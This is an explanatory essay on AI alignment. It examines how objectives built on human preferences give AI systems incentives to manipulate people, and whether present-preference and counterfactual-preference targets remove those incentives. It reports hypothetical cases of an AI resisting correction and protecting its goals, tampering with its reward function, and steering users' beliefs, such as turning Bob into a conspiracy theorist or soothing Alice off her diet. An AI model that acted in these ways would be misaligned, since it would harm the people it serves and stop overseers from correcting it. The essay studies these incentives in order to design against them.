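# Present-preference and counterfactual-preference targets as fixes for AI manipulation incentives in partly realist objectives

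## How an AI can gain by changing what people want

Many AI systems work toward a score that depends on what people want. A recommender system, the software that picks posts or videos for a user, earns points when the user clicks, and developers train chatbots on ratings from human judges. Developers hope the system will adapt to people's preferences, but it can also raise its score by shifting those preferences toward something easier to satisfy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, treat this as an incentive problem because training can reward the shift even if nobody intended it.

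*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, a user with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later requests unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than pressing her about her diet. So it soothes her and goes along with her old eating habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though when she made the request she might well have been horrified by this outcome.

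Researchers have proposed two kinds of design meant to ensure that the assistant gains nothing by changing Alice's wishes. A *present-preference target* scores all future outcomes by the preferences people have when the AI chooses, or had at the start, so the assistant would be judged by what Alice wanted when she asked for help. A *counterfactual-preference target* scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the AI had followed some fixed *default policy*, often doing nothing. The assistant would then be judged by what Alice would have wanted if it hadn't soothed her.

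Both designs assume that the objective consists only of preferences. Some people think an AI should also be guided by moral truth, meaning facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's preferences. It is unclear how much protection the two designs still give when the objective includes those facts too. Suppose the moral part gives credit for people's peace of mind. The AI can then raise its score again by soothing Alice, even though her altered preferences don't count.

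### An objective with two parts

Call the part of an AI's objective that scores outcomes by what people want the *preference component*, P, and the part that scores them by moral facts the *moral-truth component*, M. An objective with both is a *mixed objective*. Its basic form is

U = w·M + (1 − w)·P,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on moral truth. At w = 0 only preferences count. At w = 1 they count only so far as morality itself gives them weight.

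Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts to put into M. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, divides it into two claims, that people who make moral judgements mean to report facts and that some of those reports are true. A rival view holds that people who make moral judgements are voicing tastes or preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some accounts of realism add that the facts do not depend on human thought and practice. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls realism that includes such objectivity "robust".

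M has to refer to robust moral facts, which don't depend on people's opinions. If moral facts followed opinions, an AI could change the facts by changing the opinions, and M would in effect be a preference component. The analysis of incentives doesn't depend on whether robust realism is true, because the incentives follow from the objective as written, and a designer who believes in robust realism can write M into it.

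One reason to want something like M is that people's choices may be mistaken. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that, for this reason, an AI can't be made ethical just by learning from their existing choices. He thinks the harder task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, and he does not conclude that designers should find the true moral theory and build it in. So a mixed objective is controversial even among those who think preferences are not enough.

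### Preferences that move

The standard mathematical model of an AI that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R assigns each step a number, its reward. The AI's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid where an agent pushes stones around. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks, and a diamond there is worth the same at every step.

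Carroll and colleagues do not assume that constancy. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a variable θ for the person's current evaluative state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else about them that affects how they would rate an event. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same event can therefore get different scores from Alice before and after the soothing. The formalism does not specify which θ to use for scoring, so the designer has to choose.

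The most natural-looking choice is real-time scoring, which rates each step by the state the person is in at that step. The AI then maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ,

with H terms in all. Recommender systems that optimise engagement over many steps already do roughly this, since each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong in an example called Conspiracy Influence. Bob starts out in his natural state. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His ratings of the two actions depend on his state:

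| | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| AI shows conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10·H. Showing the content at every step earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100·H − 200. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, and over ten the totals are 800 and 100. For horizons of three steps or more, the best policy under real-time scoring is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Bob in his natural state would want the AI never to show him such content, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. But that objection counts only once, as the −100 on the first step, because Bob no longer holds it afterward.

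The result does not depend on these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two evaluative states, a deterministic world and an irreversible change. If the highest average reward per step that the AI can reach is greater after the change than without it, real-time scoring will favour the change once the horizon is long enough. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because inaction would reverse his change, but the same arithmetic applies.) A short horizon would protect Bob, but it would not help in every case. Clickbait earns its reward within a single step, while the resulting loss of the user's trust in the recommendations only enters the sum over a longer horizon.

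Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which casts doubt on the idea that a good formalism should favour the natural Bob's preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired she does not want the nudge, but when she is energised she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and against it. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are exactly the same as in Bob's case, so the mathematics cannot explain why many people would mind the nudge much less than the conspiracy content.

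### Reading incentives off a diagram

We can calculate what the AI will do to Bob because the example gives every number. For a real system nobody has those numbers, but people may know roughly what affects what, and that is enough to draw a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with nodes for the agent's decisions, the quantities that make up its score, and everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

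*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws such a diagram for a recommender system. Arrows run from the posts it shows to the user's later opinions and clicks, and from the opinions to the clicks, which are the score. An agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive, or *control incentive* for short, over a variable X if it could gain by setting X as a means to its objective. To test for this formally, suppose the agent could pick a decision d purely for its effect on X, while its actual decision still had all its other effects. Let U_{X_d} be the resulting score. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from that of the actual score U.

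From this definition, Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive over X is possible only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through X to the score. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to the score, changing X does not affect the score. In the recommender diagram, posts → opinions → clicks is a complete path, so the system may gain by shaping opinions. For example, it could show posts that stir strong emotions, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

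Even if a system would benefit from changing a variable, it has no incentive to control that variable unless its decisions can affect it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake and is scored on the user's fitness. The user's physical activity affects fitness, so the system would benefit from controlling it. But the paper's diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to the activity, so under the later path rule there is no control incentive. The method's weakness is that it depends on the diagram being correct. If a low-calorie recommendation left the user too tired to walk, the diagram would be missing an arrow, and the conclusion that there is no control incentive would be wrong.

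The rule also can't prove that a control incentive exists. A missing path rules one out for every set of numbers that fits the diagram, but a path means only that some set of numbers would produce one. The real influence along an arrow might be zero, or too small to be worth exploiting. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to establish that such incentives are absent. A diagram also can't rank incentives by strength, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system acts on them.

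The definition of a control incentive excludes *side effects*, which are effects that are not a means to the objective. For example, a recommender might polarise its users by showing them what they like, even though the polarisation does not further its objective. Control incentives also differ from intentions, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tie to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. A control incentive instead concerns what an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable.

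### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

The mathematics so far does not define manipulation. In everyday use, the word covers tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail, and gaslighting, in which one person makes another doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*). Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four elements in existing definitions: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. Covertness, meaning that people are unaware of the influence, does most to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People know about the influence in both, but they assent only to persuasion. Manipulation can also rely entirely on true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can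 bring up real recent crashes.

Covertness and harm are hard to put into a reward function, so the formal papers mostly measure influence. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, an AI influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how θ develops over time, compared with a default policy of inaction. Because θ includes beliefs, an assistant that tells Alice a true and relevant fact about her diet can count as influencing her as easily as one that lulls her. Experimenters face the same difficulty. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, but its experiment measures belief shift, which is how far people's beliefs move during a conversation.

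A fix that removes every incentive to influence people would also remove useful ones. Carroll and colleagues point to software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The software would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

The papers also differ on what counts as an incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever all of its optimal policies change the course of θ, even by accident. They imagine an AI scored only on how random its actions are. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, the objective creates an incentive for influence under their definition, but the shift is only a side effect under the definition of Everitt and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues' narrower definition fits the two designs better, since the designs try to remove the AI's gain from changed preferences,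 and people's preferences can still change without that gain.

### Five routes from changed minds to a higher score

In a mixed objective, paths can run from the AI's decisions through people's minds to P, to M, or to the weight between them.

Bob's case is an example of the *scoring route*, in which the AI gains because changed preferences give the same outcome a higher score. The conspiracy content is the same at every step, but its rating rises from −100 to +100. Present-preference targets, including current-reward-function optimization, aim to close this route.

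On the *behaviour route*, people with changed preferences act differently, which leads to outcomes that the AI scores higher. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human player comes to like whichever task he does. A robot scored by the player's original taste for delivering plates gains by keeping him away from the onions, because he would deliver fewer plates if he came to like onions. The scoring rule stays the same throughout. This route also doesn't require a preference component. An AI whose moral-truth component rewards the relief of poverty could gain by making people more generous.

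An AI can use the *mental-state route* when the moral-truth component scores people's attitudes or feelings directly. The clearest example is act utilitarianism, which Gabriel describes as the theory that the right action creates the most happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. If M has that form, the AI can gain by soothing Alice even when P has no weight. Robust realism doesn't prevent this, because a moral fact can be independent of what anyone prefers and still be a fact about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the moral status of an action usually depends in part on things like the pleasure and pain it causes.

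An AI can't observe moral truth or people's preferences directly. It has to estimate both, and much of its evidence will be what people say and choose. On the *evidence route*, it gains by influencing the human judgements it uses as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call feedback tampering. In their example, an agent is supposed to learn from its user whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. A milder case may already exist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because the people who rated their answers approved of an authoritative tone.

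In the *weight route*, the AI gains by influencing w, which determines how much each component of its objective counts. The mixed objective can be written as U = P + w·(M − P), so a larger w raises U when M is higher than P, and a smaller w raises it when P is higher. Suppose a committee has set w at 0.5, and M is 80 and P is 40 on a common scale. U is then 60. If the AI persuades the committee to raise w to 0.9, U rises to 76, though nobody is better off and the only preferences that have changed are about the weight.

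## Scoring outcomes by people's present preferences

The idea behind present-preference targets comes from work on machines that can rewrite their own code. Researchers worried that such a machine would swap its own goal for an easier one, and they were not considering human preferences. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and a routine that searches for proofs. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the program doesn't just take the first improvement it finds. It must also pass up every improvement whose value it can't prove.

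The utility function is part of the code, so the program could in principle rewrite that too. If it judged a new utility function by that function itself, it would do best to adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Schmidhuber's rule prevents this. In a later paper, quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he noted that any such rewrite has to be "useful according to the present utility function". *Model-based Utility Functions* reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of agent. Both results fit Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems in general can be expected to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it.

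Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this protection holds. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates its own future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It types the command, and from then on it only has to make sure that nobody reverses it. This is real-time scoring again, with the agent's own goal in place of Bob's opinions.
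- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself. Typing the command makes no difference to its calculations, so it may wreck itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that its altered self would play differently. It leaves the command alone, because an agent that gets full utility for any move will win fewer games.

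Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The earlier proof showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The new proof covers the agent's utility function but not the information that goes into it, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. The protection is also a drawback if the designers chose the wrong utility function, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal over time, it will prefer to stop learning.

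### One changed subscript

The approach now goes by the name *current-reward-function optimization*, and the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues states it as a change of formula. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and let Θ_t be the settings of the reward function at that step. (Θ plays the same part here as θ did for Bob and Alice.) An ordinary agent choosing at step k maximises the expected value of

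Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over the later steps t = k+1, …, m.

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

Only the subscript on Θ differs. This closes the scoring route, because the settings Θ_k are already in place when the agent chooses, and making later settings more generous can't raise its score. An AI that started with Bob in his natural state would score the conspiracy content −100 at every step and leave him alone.

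In practice, the agent needs a model of the world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe an agent that simulates the probable results of different policies and evaluates each simulated future by "the current or initial reward function". The choice between the two hardly matters for a program whose reward function rarely changes, but it matters a lot for people, because their preferences change and so "current" and "initial" give two different targets.

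The *frozen* version always uses the preferences people had at the start, Θ_0. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. In the *rolling* version, the AI makes a new plan for the next H steps at each step k and judges the whole plan by Θ_k, the preferences people have at that step. If Alice changes her mind about her diet, the frozen assistant keeps following her first request, while the rolling assistant switches to the new one.

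### Rocks, diamonds and the correctable agent

A rolling agent's objective may change from one step to the next. It could spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after its reward function changes, push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent. They distinguish agents that account for later changes to their own objective when planning ("TI-considering") from agents that ignore them ("TI-ignoring").

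They show the difference with a new version of the grid where an agent pushes stones around. The reward at each step is now

R_t = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but they have set the values the wrong way round. The grid also contains a user and two special squares. If the agent steps onto the user's square, the user corrects both values. If it steps onto a special square, it flips one of the values itself. The settings lead to these scores per step:

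| In the goal area | Initial settings (rock +1, diamond −1) | After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | +2 |

An ordinary agent's reward at each step depends on the settings at that step, so its best strategy is to set both values to +1 and then gather both rocks and diamonds.

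The considering agent judges everything by the initial settings. It predicts that meeting the user would make it gather diamonds later, and each diamond loses a point under the initial settings. So it avoids the user and the special squares, and gathers rocks. It is the same as the realistic agent of 2016 and resists correction for the same reason.

The ignoring agent plans as if it would keep gathering rocks whatever happened. The user stands in its way, next to a wall, and the agent calculates that a detour would gain nothing. It therefore walks over the user's square, receives the corrected values and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. It also has no reason to flip the values itself. Its false belief about its own future makes it correctable, although the same kind of belief put the ignorant chess player at risk of wrecking itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice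 open. Designers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function should prefer the considering agent, and those who expect to change the reward function should prefer the ignoring one. Designers may make this choice unknowingly when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, may naturally produce ignoring agents, and that some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may produce considering ones.

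The general results rest on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the causal influence diagram:

1. The reward function is *private*. It affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
2. The reward function is *uninformative*. Its settings don't help to predict what the world will do next.
3. The reward function is *state-based*. The score for a step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the settings at that step.

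According to Claim 2 in the paper, if all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. According to Claim 3, which needs only the first and third assumptions, an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the assumptions may not fully hold in many situations. If other agents can see the reward function, it isn't private, and an agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the settings are informative, a considering agent may tamper with them because it would learn something useful from the user's reaction.

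### When the reward function is a person's mind

Assumption 1 is plausible for a reward function in a computer file, because the file does nothing except steer the agent. But suppose that Θ stands for what a person wants. The AI can keep a private record of her wishes and use that record for scoring, but the wishes themselves stay in her head, and she acts on them. She buys food, votes, and clicks on videos, and each of these acts changes the state of the world. The diagram therefore needs an extra arrow, and a new path appears:

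AI's action → what the person wants → what the person does → outcome → score under her old preferences.

This is the behaviour route, and fixing the scoring rule does not block it. It has the same structure as the path that gave the considering agent its reason to avoid the user, but with the person in place of the AI's later self, so building an agent that ignores changes in its own objective doesn't help. The agent still predicts how the person will behave, and Claim 3 no longer applies.

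Carroll and colleagues give an example that they acknowledge is somewhat contrived. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can leave him alone, or it can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three or four units. By his original preferences, his present habit scores −1 a day. If the AI makes him aim for three, he drinks the two units he originally wanted, and that score rises to 0. By his new preferences, the same day scores −5, because he is worried and still misses his target. An AI scored by Charlie's original preferences therefore gains by changing what he wants, even though the scoring rule stays fixed.

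In the cooking game, the AI gains by preventing a change in the human player's preferences. His reward has three parts: the change in the game's score, θ for each onion he delivers to a pot, and 1 − θ for each plate he delivers to the counter. Each onion moves θ halfway toward 1, and each plate moves it halfway toward 0, so he comes to like whichever task he does. A finished dish is worth 25 points and takes three onions but only one plate.

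Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and cares only about plates. A robot with real-time scoring would gain by teaching him to like onions, because there are more of them to deliver. It could block the plates until he gave up and fetched onions instead. A robot that uses his initial preferences has the opposite incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine that the player wanders to the far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing of interest and decides to go back. He could carry an onion to a pot on the way with almost no extra effort, which would raise the game's score. But that one onion would move θ to ½, so the robot gains by stopping him from picking it up or from putting it in the pot. The argument is based on the rules of the game, not on a trained robot's behaviour, so it shows that the incentive can arise but not how often a real system would find it.

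The new scoring rule therefore still gave the robot an incentive to encourage certain tastes in the player, though different ones than before.

A rolling version with foresight has a second reason to keep people's preferences as they are. Suppose Alice's assistant foresees that it will stop helping with her diet once she no longer cares about it. By her present preferences that would be a loss, so the assistant gains by keeping her from changing her mind, and it might hide a good argument for relaxing the diet. If the assistant ignores how its own objective will change, it still has the first reason, because Alice would buy different food if she changed her mind.

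Assumption 3 can fail for people as well, since some preferences are about preferences. Alice may want to become someone who enjoys vegetables. The score for a future day then depends partly on what she wants on that day, so an assistant that serves her present preferences has an incentive to change her tastes. She wants that change, so the design can still work as intended when the assumption fails.

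### Lock-in and the Writer's Curse

Preferences can also go wrong when the AI gains nothing from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences at the start and then train it to serve those preferences over long conversations. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, after the "value lock-in" that other writers fear for whole societies. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, an objective fixed to his initial preferences rewards showing him conspiracy content forever, and drawing him back in if he recovers.

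Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in one frame of mind may repeat that they want to stay in it.

An assistant with a frozen target can also cause people to lose the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues give an example called the Writer's Curse, adapted from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he will then rate each step of that life at −10. Carroll and colleagues add that it is easy to construct cases in which the later self is arbitrarily unhappy.

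In these cases the changes of mind are side effects. The conspiracy content scores the same under Bob's initial preferences whether or not he still believes it, and Derek's assistant is rewarded for the poetry, not for his aversion to it. With Charlie and the cook, by contrast, the AI gains through the preference that it changes or protects. A diagram could therefore correctly show no control incentive in Derek's case, even though the outcome is no better for him.

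Some of these problems belong only to the frozen version. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for both versions, and they differ as follows:

| Starting point | Frozen version | Rolling version |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is a conspiracy theorist | Shows him conspiracy content for ever | Shows it only while he remains one |
| Derek longs to be a poet | Keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it | Encourages him until he hates it, then stops |
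| A reader enjoys clickbait | Serves clickbait even after it has disillusioned the reader | Serves clickbait until the reader is disillusioned, then news |
| Diana is tired and wants no nudges | Never nudges her to exercise | Nudges her only when she is energised |

The rolling version responds to regret only after it occurs. It still leads Derek into a life he will hate, because his later opinion doesn't count when the choice is made. It also gives the reader clickbait until the reader's trust is gone. In the clickbait case, both versions do worse than real-time scoring with a long horizon, which at least includes the reader's later disappointment in the total. Carroll and colleagues judge the frozen version's treatment of Derek and the reader undesirable, but note that this is a moral judgement others may reject.

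### The authority of present preferences

One argument for present-preference targets is consent, which favours the frozen version, at least when the person has asked for it. When Alice asks her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food, she is trying to bind her future self, and an assistant that gives in has broken the arrangement she agreed to. Another argument is autonomy, which favours the rolling version. If Alice later orders fast food with a clear head, an assistant that refuses because of something she said months ago seems paternalistic.

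Present-preference and counterfactual-preference targets both give an AI reason to distrust approval that it has produced itself. Carroll and colleagues discuss Paul and Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterward by their own judgement. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge may pass this test by changing that judgement. Alice's soothing assistant would pass, since she ends up truly satisfied, but it would fail if judged by her preferences at the time of her request.

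Parfit's work offers some support for giving the present special authority. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, he doubts that anyone can in practice evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at some particular moment. His "present-aim theory" holds that people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to the aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare this with scoring by initial preferences, but add that the match may require planning afresh at each step, as the rolling version does. A person who acts on her present aims can drop them tomorrow, but an AI scored by her initial preferences will keep serving them. Parfit's theory is also about what it is rational for a person to do, and does not by itself show that an AI with power over her future should do the same on her behalf.

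The main objection to using present preferences is that people often have good reason to change their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels and over several time horizons, so an AI that follows a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. What Alice wants this evening and what she wants for her health are both present preferences, so someone must still decide which to put into Θ_k. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar objection about whole societies, whose values shift through cultural drift, generational change or sudden changes in circumstances. An AI with a fixed target will miss these shifts. The paper applies this criticism to personalised assistants too, because they treat the preferences they currently infer as the target.

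But the latest preferences aren't always the best informed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's moral preferences over several sessions and found that some participants gradually came to use fewer features of the scenarios in their decisions. An AI should arguably ignore this change, because designers want the choices people make when they have considered all the information. But the simpler later choices might be the participants' well-formed views, which the AI should follow. The choices alone don't show which interpretation is right. The paper concludes that alignment requires understanding why people's preferences change, and neither the frozen nor the rolling formula accounts for those reasons.

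Philosophers who write about changing selves have tried to give later preferences some weight without letting them decide everything. Bykvist argues that someone making a decision that spans time should consider how each person she might become would evaluate the world that person would live in, rather than judging from a single moment's point of view. On this view, Derek's future aversion to poetry counts against making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues object that this relies on trusting the judgement of future selves, which is questionable when an AI may have shaped them. For example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he would favor the content that converted him.

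Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utility functions of a person's different selves. In Diana's case, the result depends on the weights. Tired Diana rates being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100, while energised Diana rates them at −100 and +100. If v is the weight on tired Diana, leaving her alone scores 110v − 100 and nudging her scores 100 − 200v. Leaving her alone scores higher only if v is above 20/31, or about 65%. Bob's ratings have the same structure, so the same threshold applies to the weight on his natural self. Anyone who wants the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob must weight the two pairs of selves differently, and must justify the difference by something other than the ratings.

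Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's approach a significant step forward but see two difficulties. A person who reconsiders the weights at every decision can end up with inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the ratings, because natural Bob's −100 for conspiracy content may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a Bob who believes it. Ullmann-Margalit is more pessimistic and doubts that anyone can choose rationally in decisions that transform the person making them, since the decision also changes the standards for judging it.

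Pettigrew suggests a stricter test for nudges than Paul and Sunstein's, under which people should agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. This would protect Alice from the soothing and Bob from the conspiracy content. The push toward poetry fails too, because Derek would welcome it beforehand but not afterward. If Diana's ratings are taken at face value, the test also forbids nudging her while she is tired, however glad she would be afterward.

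Neither version of the present-preference target depends on what caused a change of mind. Suppose Alice gives up her diet, either on her doctor's advice or because the assistant soothed her. The frozen assistant disregards the change in both cases, and the rolling assistant accepts it in both. A counterfactual-preference target is meant to distinguish these cases by using the preferences she would have had if the assistant had not intervened.

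## Scoring outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI

A counterfactual-preference target scores the assistant by Alice's old wish to eat better if she would have kept to her diet without the assistant's soothing. If her doctor would have talked her out of the diet anyway, the target uses her new wish.

Everitt and colleagues call the formal version a *counterfactual reward function*. It works in three steps:

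1. The designers fix a default policy, which the paper calls π^safe. It should influence what people want as little as possible, and the AI can't adjust it to raise its score.
2. The AI predicts how people's preferences would develop if it followed this policy. Let Θ̃_t be the preferences it predicts for step t.
3. The AI chooses its real actions to maximise the expected value of Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t), where S_t is the state of the world that those actions lead to.

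The outcomes are real, but the preferences that score them are hypothetical.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent following π^safe would go to the user's square and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the user would then correct both values, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by flipping the values itself or avoiding the user.

The default policy in this example, π^safe, has the agent act. If it kept the agent on its starting square, nobody would correct the values, and the agent would predict that rocks still counted +1. A default policy has to influence people's preferences as little as possible while still giving them a chance to express those preferences.

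### Two worlds in one diagram

Everitt and colleagues represent the design with a *twin network*, a causal influence diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy represents the actual world, where the agent's actions affect both Alice's circumstances and her preferences. The other represents the world in which π^safe chose the actions. Each reward has one arrow from the actual state of the world and another from the counterfactual preferences. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the counterfactual preferences, so soothing Alice can't change the preferences used to score the result.

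Alice's actual preferences still matter because they are evidence of what she would have wanted, which the agent can't know for certain. A path therefore runs from her actual preferences through the agent's later decisions to the score. According to Claim 5 in the paper, if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for it is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart.

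This guarantee is weaker than Claim 3, under which an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function. The remaining incentive is often useful, because it gives the assistant a reason to ask Alice what she wants and why. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might speed up its learning by interrogating people forcefully or by other undesirable means.

Claim 5 also needs the privacy assumption, which fails for people, so the AI can still have an incentive to change people's preferences in order to change their behaviour. Without the AI, Charlie would still want two units of water a day, so his counterfactual preferences are the same as his original ones. Carroll and colleagues find that the highest-scoring policy is again to make him anxious enough to aim for three units.

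### Natural shifts

Carroll and colleagues have their own version of the design, called the natural shifts reward. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here π_noop is a policy of inaction, and P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t if the AI followed it. The inner sum averages the person's possible ratings, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if there is a 30% chance that Alice would have given up her diet by June without the assistant, then in June the ratings she would give after quitting get a weight of 0.3, and the ratings she would give while still dieting get 0.7. The formula uses the probabilities estimated at the start, whereas the agent in the twin network can revise its estimate as it learns more about her.

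If the person's preferences wouldn't have changed without the AI, all the probability stays on θ₀, and the formula becomes the frozen present-preference target. This is true, at least from the usual starting points, in the five small examples for which Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies, and the two objectives lead to the same actions in all five.

The frozen target and natural-shift scoring favor different plans if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, because inaction would return him to his natural state after one step. The frozen target rewards showing him conspiracy content forever. Natural-shift scoring uses the conspiracy theorist's ratings for the first step only and natural Bob's ratings after that. The AI's best plan is then to show the content once, for +100, and do nothing afterward, which lets Bob recover and earns +10 a step. The total over ten steps is 190.

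This result depends on starting the default at a fixed date. Suppose the AI instead makes a new plan at each step and predicts how Bob would develop if it did nothing *from now on*. Each step it takes is then the first step of a new plan, so the AI scores it by the preferences Bob has at that moment. It shows him the content, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and the calculation gives the same result at the next step. Carroll and colleagues list this as the optimal policy when the AI replans. A fixed starting date prevents this, but the longer the system runs, the more years of hypothetical history it has to predict.

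Diana's case has the same numbers but a less welcome result. If she starts out energised, she would become tired again without the trainer. With a fixed starting date, the trainer nudges her once and then leaves her on the couch, even though energised Diana wants it to keep nudging her.

### A fact outside the AI's future

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea of a counterfactual reward function partly to the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, who developed it in papers and online forum posts. In one post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, he observes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give people almost any values. He suggests that defining preferences counterfactually could stop an AI from exploiting this, but adds that it isn't fully clear how to write such a definition.

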